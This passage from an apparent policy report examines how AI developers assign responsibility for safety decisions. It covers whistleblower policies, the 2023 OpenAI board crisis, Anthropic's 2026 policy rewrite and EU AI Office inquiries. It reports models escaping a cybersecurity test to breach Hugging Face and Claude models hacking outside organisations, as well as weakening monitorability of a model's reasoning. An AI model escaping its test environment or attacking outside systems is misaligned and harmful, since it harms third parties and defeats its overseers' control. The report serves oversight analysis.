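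**OpenAI.** The low score is misleading because it is based on the framework alone. The Preparedness Framework doesn't promise that OpenAI won't retaliate against staff who raise concerns, but it directs them to the Raising Concerns Policy, which makes that promise and recognises their right to go to government agencies. The policy was already public in July 2025, so OpenAI met the duty on paper at both dates.

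Microsoft's framework lets employees use the company's existing reporting channels to raise concerns about the framework or how staff carry it out. They can remain anonymous, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. Because the framework mentions only internal channels, Microsoft partly meets the duty on paper.

xAI's August 2025 framework promises whistleblower protection to staff who report breaches of the framework, or who report to "relevant government agencies regarding imminent threats to public safety". Many systemic risks aren't imminent, though. An engineer who believed that a model two generations away would be able to help build a biological weapon might have to wait until the threat was close to report it to an agency with protection. xAI partly meets the duty on paper. It did not show this in July 2025, when it had only a draft that applied to future models.

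The Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta frameworks contain little or nothing on staff raising concerns. But Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company are listed on Nasdaq, which requires a public code of conduct that protects people who report questionable behaviour. Such a code would protect an employee who revealed that a colleague had falsified a safety test, but it may not protect one who believed the model was dangerous even though everyone had followed the rules. The three companies partly meet the duty on paper because of these general codes. On their frameworks alone, they would be rated "not shown".

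**Mistral AI** has published neither a framework nor a whistleblower policy, so it has not shown that it meets the duty. Its staff in Paris still have better legal protection than most of their American counterparts. French law implements the Directive and requires a company of Mistral's size to have an internal reporting channel.

| Developer | Channel for framework breaches | Anonymous reports | Retaliation banned | Reports to authorities protected | July 2025 | Late 2026 |
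|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its separate policy | Partly met on paper | Met on paper |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its separate policy | Yes, in its separate policy | Met on paper | Met on paper |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the framework | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| xAI | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Only for imminent threats | Not shown | Partly met on paper |
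| Google DeepMind | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | In a general code | Not in the framework | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Amazon | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | In a general code | Not in the framework | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
| Meta | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | In a general code | Not in the framework | Partly met on paper | Partly met on paper |
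| Mistral AI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Of the passages Stelling and colleagues quote from these eight companies, only Anthropic's identifies who receives a report. A channel to the legal department may work quite differently from one to a director, because lawyers have a duty to protect the company, which can conflict with the interests of the person making the report. G42's framework, which tied for the highest score, provides for anonymous reporting and prompt handling of reports, but the quoted passages don't ban retaliation, so it would earn only "partly met on paper" under the test used here.

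### What outsiders can check

Under the Code, a company can post its whistleblower policy on an internal website for workers instead of publishing it. But former employees, job applicants and many contractors can't read the policy there, and outside experts can't point out its weaknesses.

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that hadn't. Two of these, xAI and Anthropic, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they did have one. After Anthropic published its policy, the AI Whistleblower Initiative counted four of six major companies that still hadn't.

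The Information reports that an unnamed company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign to get companies to publish their policies. Companies shouldn't threaten people for asking to see a policy, even if they may reasonably fear that activists would read it uncharitably.

The initiative rates only how open companies are about their policies, not how well the policies protect anyone. Its ratings also have less independent confirmation than the number of publications suggests, because Karl Koch, who founded the initiative, also co-wrote the guide to the Directive and the article criticising SB 53. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and it is easy to check whether a policy is on a company's website, but judgements about the quality of the policies need more caution.

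The campaign's second demand was that companies publish figures on how often staff use the channels and what happens to their reports. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* noted that no major AI company did this, though many firms in other industries do. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* confirms that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures when Anthropic's policy came out.

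These figures would be direct evidence for one of the Code's indicators, that staff actively use the internal channels. But a year without reports at a company with 3,000 employees could mean that nothing went wrong, that managers settled problems informally, or that staff were afraid to report them. Several such years would be a bad sign if a staff survey also found low trust. Small numbers could help managers identify who made a report, so a company might publish only yearly totals and give its board the details.

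The campaign's organisers interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies and found that many didn't know about, understand or trust their company's internal channels. The interviews don't show how common this is, because people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. But lack of awareness is easy to fix, and the Code's yearly notice is meant to fix it.

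### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

A more recent case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish retaliation. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and warning about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI denied any connection and said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. The executive denies discriminating against anyone.

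The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can have a genuine complaint about someone and also be glad of a reason to dismiss them.

If the Directive had applied, the burden would have been on OpenAI to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the warnings. But in January 2026 the Directive didn't yet cover breaches of the AI Act, and it wouldn't normally cover an executive on an American contract anyway. SB 53 had just taken effect, but concerns about children using a product would probably not meet its threshold for catastrophic risk. The Code's indicator might not have applied either, because the reported objections were internal and may not have concerned systemic risk.

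Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a dismissal discourages other staff even if nobody can prove the motive. OpenAI could reduce that effect without discussing the case in public. Before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could have someone independent of the executives review the decision, such as a director or an outside lawyer appointed by the board. The review would also protect the company by giving it evidence of its reasons if the employee later alleged retaliation.

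## Testing the written structure against what companies did

The verdicts on each duty judge public text. To find out whether a written structure governs real decisions, an outsider has to take a decision that became public and compare what happened with the procedure the company had written down. Four questions cover most of this:

- Who had the authority on paper?
- Who made the decision?
- Who knew about it, and did they learn of it before or after?
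- What happened next?

The cases that outsiders can study this way aren't typical. Journalists report on dismissals and abandoned promises, while a routine release that followed every step leaves little public record. Outsiders can learn from these cases how a structure fails, but not how often it fails.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, who was both chief executive and a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. They also removed the sixth director, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

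The people with formal authority therefore did make the decision, but they told almost nobody beforehand. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard shortly before the public did, and most staff learned of it from the announcement. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their board seats.

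The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. The decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, according to the summary, and the directors made it quickly, without a full inquiry.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account two months later. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because giving a board inaccurate information about safety processes is one way to lose its trust. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence.

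If Toner is right, the directors relied on Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise, for what they knew about safety, so they had little independent evidence to show staff and investors when they dismissed him. Measure 8.1 of the Code is meant to prevent this by having someone other than the chief executive provide assurance to the board.

The directors also had a problem that no reporting line would have solved. Employees and Microsoft could together undo a legally valid decision, because the employees could leave as a group and Microsoft could hire them. AI Lab Watch concluded that it is dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches the documents. Anyone reading a framework should therefore also ask who could make a decision unworkable without having a vote on it. At Anthropic this power may be formal, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together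 overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Who approved Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Under both the old and new versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust.

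On paper, the board approved the change after consulting the trust. The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the directors' votes or the trust's advice. Outsiders can tell who had the authority to approve the change, but not whether anyone with a formal role objected. The public learned of the new version on the day it took effect, too late to influence it.

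In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy, Holden Karnofsky (2026) takes "significant responsibility" for the rewrite and describes pushing for the change for about a year. He had worked on the policy as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so the rewrite's main author had a close personal tie to a member of the board that approved it. Anthropic could answer any concern about this by stating whether she took part in the vote.

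The trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the board could delete that approval requirement. The trust could respond only afterwards, by replacing the directors it elects. A simple remedy would be to require the trust's consent to any amendment that reduces its powers.

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

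Karnofsky adds a practical argument. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next dangerous thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the protections those thresholds implied in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. GovAI describes the resulting pressure on the company's risk assessments as a perverse incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

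That admission bears on Measure 8.3, under which risk assessors should have the incentives and independence to judge risk without bias. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences of a finding less severe. It could also have protected the assessors, for example by having someone with no stake in the release decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the rewrite left that decision with the same two executives.

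Critics mostly objected to what Anthropic had led people to believe. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. A defender replied that the old text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that Anthropic might always change the text. The first critic answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

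Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but was surprised that so few critics specified who had promised what. GovAI explains that the original policy had an exception only for an extreme emergency, and that the second version broadened it to cover a competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. The pause commitment was therefore conditional before 2026, though few readers seem to have understood it that way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made its original commitments. He had, however, helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023.

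Nothing public suggests that Anthropic broke its procedure for changing the policy. But the case shows a limit of that procedure, which lets the people bound by a rule propose its removal. Anthropic also revises the policy often, and issued four more versions between April and July 2026. GovAI's analysis was fairly sympathetic to the rewrite, on the ground that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It still suggested that Anthropic could require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. That would have given the directors a regular role in decisions in exchange for the lost commitment.

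### Two contested releases in 2026

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, discusses two releases that raise questions about who made the decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, which it disclosed in the accompanying safety document, the system card. OpenAI's position was that the model's underlying alignment was the main safeguard, and that it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. Martino Lena considers such decisions defensible, but argues that companies present them as technical findings when they are partly judgements about acceptable risk. Better tests could measure how much monitoring OpenAI had lost, but OpenAI would still have to judge how much loss was acceptable.

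Under OpenAI's written structure, the Safety Advisory Group should have advised on this release, the chief executive or a delegate should have decided, and the Safety and Security Committee could have halted it. The disclosure is in the company's name, so it doesn't show whether the group supported the release or whether the committee knew beforehand about the loss of monitoring. OpenAI's promise about further losses raises the same question of who does what, since it depends on someone measuring the next loss and someone being willing to refuse a release because of it.

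When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 35 and fails 25. Its score is 75% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. With a danger threshold of 60%, the model would need stronger safeguards only if refusals counted as successes.

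OpenAI chose the cautious rule, which is more likely to overestimate a danger than to miss one. But a company could change such a rule between two models without anyone above the evaluation team noticing. Under the Code's arrangement for large developers, the executive who monitors risk should be responsible for the rule, and the board's overseers should be told about any change that affects whether a model crosses a threshold.

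Martino Lena's other case is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to it before release. Days later, chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena suggests that good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could explain either decision.

Anthropic probably didn't break its policy here. Version 3.0 provides for outside tests "as appropriate" and commits Anthropic to an external review of Risk Reports only in limited circumstances. It doesn't give any government institute a right to test a model first. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could therefore make this decision alone, and the policy didn't require them to explain it. An annual check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures would find nothing wrong, even if the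 directors would have wanted the institute's results.

Resolving a dispute over whether an adviser saw a test result in time requires access to internal records. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI hadn't published the risk assessments it had promised is easier to resolve, because anyone can check whether a document is public.

### What the escapes from testing asked of those responsible

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations during tests.

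Published frameworks focus on who may release a model, but neither company was releasing one when these incidents happened. Someone had to decide that the test environments were secure enough to run a model capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic's officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't specify whether these include decisions to run risky tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards, which is a different task from checking the security of the test environment.

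The incidents also complicate the Code's division of roles. The Code prefers to make the monitoring executive responsible for risk assessments, on the assumption that research and products create the danger and testing reveals it, but in these incidents the testing itself created the danger. An executive who runs such tests owns some of the risk, so they can't be the only person who checks whether the tests are safe. A company could have its head of security approve the test environment and its internal auditor examine the controls.

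Both companies did reasonably well at informing the authorities. Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official as saying that both had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The official added that the Commission might follow up more formally.

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require reports of future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that did little damage might not meet the definition, even if it revealed the same weakness. Companies should therefore make someone responsible for telling the board about such near misses, whether or not the law requires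 a report to the authorities.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office had already begun to use its powers across the industry. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, it sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office's approach very cooperative before the requests, and took them as a sign that it now expected companies to be prepared.

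The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported around 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

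*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the questions in more detail, citing a Commission spokesperson. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had disclosed with GPT-6 Astra.

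Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not apply to the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as the first enforcement test of the rules, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

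The exemption is a good defence if the case concerns only a test of an unreleased model. It is weaker if the model was already on sale in the EU, or if the Commission focuses on how the company assesses risk for the models it sells there. The Code also expects signatories to assess risk during development, but a signatory's promise to do so can't by itself extend the Act to activities it excludes.

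None of the requests or planned investigations is reported to rest on Commitment 8. The closest reported question concerns changes to risk assessment practices, since a full answer would have to explain who now approves dangerous tests. The extra questions about Article 55 may also have covered the division of responsibility, but even then, unclear roles would more likely be evidence of inadequate risk management than a separate charge.

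### Can the Office see the judgements behind safety claims?

Martino Lena argues that the Office is "blind" to the judgements that go into a safety claim. The Code specifies when developers must disclose something, but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can report its test results fully without mentioning that someone chose the scoring rule, decided when to stop testing, or accepted weaker monitoring. The Office may then treat the result as a finding without realising that it depended on a decision, and so have no reason to ask who made that decision.

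This is what the Office receives by default, but it can ask for more. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined. Signatories have also promised to record their key decisions and justify the practices they rely on. The October requests show that the Office will ask for more than companies choose to disclose.

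For these powers to work, the Office has to know what to ask for, and a clear division of responsibilities would help. If a framework identifies who advises on a release, who decides and who oversees the decision, the Office can request each person's records:

| Decision | Records to request | What they would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra with weaker monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the papers that went to the Safety and Security Committee | Whether the advisers agreed, and whether those who could halt the release knew in time |
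| Counting refusals as successes | The approval of the scoring rule and any earlier version | Whether someone outside the evaluation team reviewed the choice |
| Releasing Mythos 5.1 without tests by the UK institute | The reasons given by the two executives who approve releases | Whether safety or the launch date decided the matter |
| Running the cybersecurity tests | The approval of the test environment | Who was responsible for the risk of an escape |

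Martino Lena's argument is much stronger for judgements that nobody wrote down. If two executives agree in a conversation that a test result is good enough, the Office can demand an explanation, but it will get one written months later by people who know that a regulator will read it. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish its own list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such judgements. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, but the Office would not dictate the decision. The Office could then compare companies and spot any whose choices differed from the rest.

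The proposal fits well with Commitment 8, provided each entry also names the person who decided and records any dissent. It would add paperwork, and companies might learn to write justifications that reveal little. A short list of what to record would reduce both problems, and could start with scoring rules, decisions to stop testing and exceptions to the usual safeguards.

Records still depend on the honesty of the company that keeps them. Uuk reports that The Future Society, other groups, and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They said the EU should be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about test results. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such a team could compare a written approval with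 what staff remember soon after the decision.
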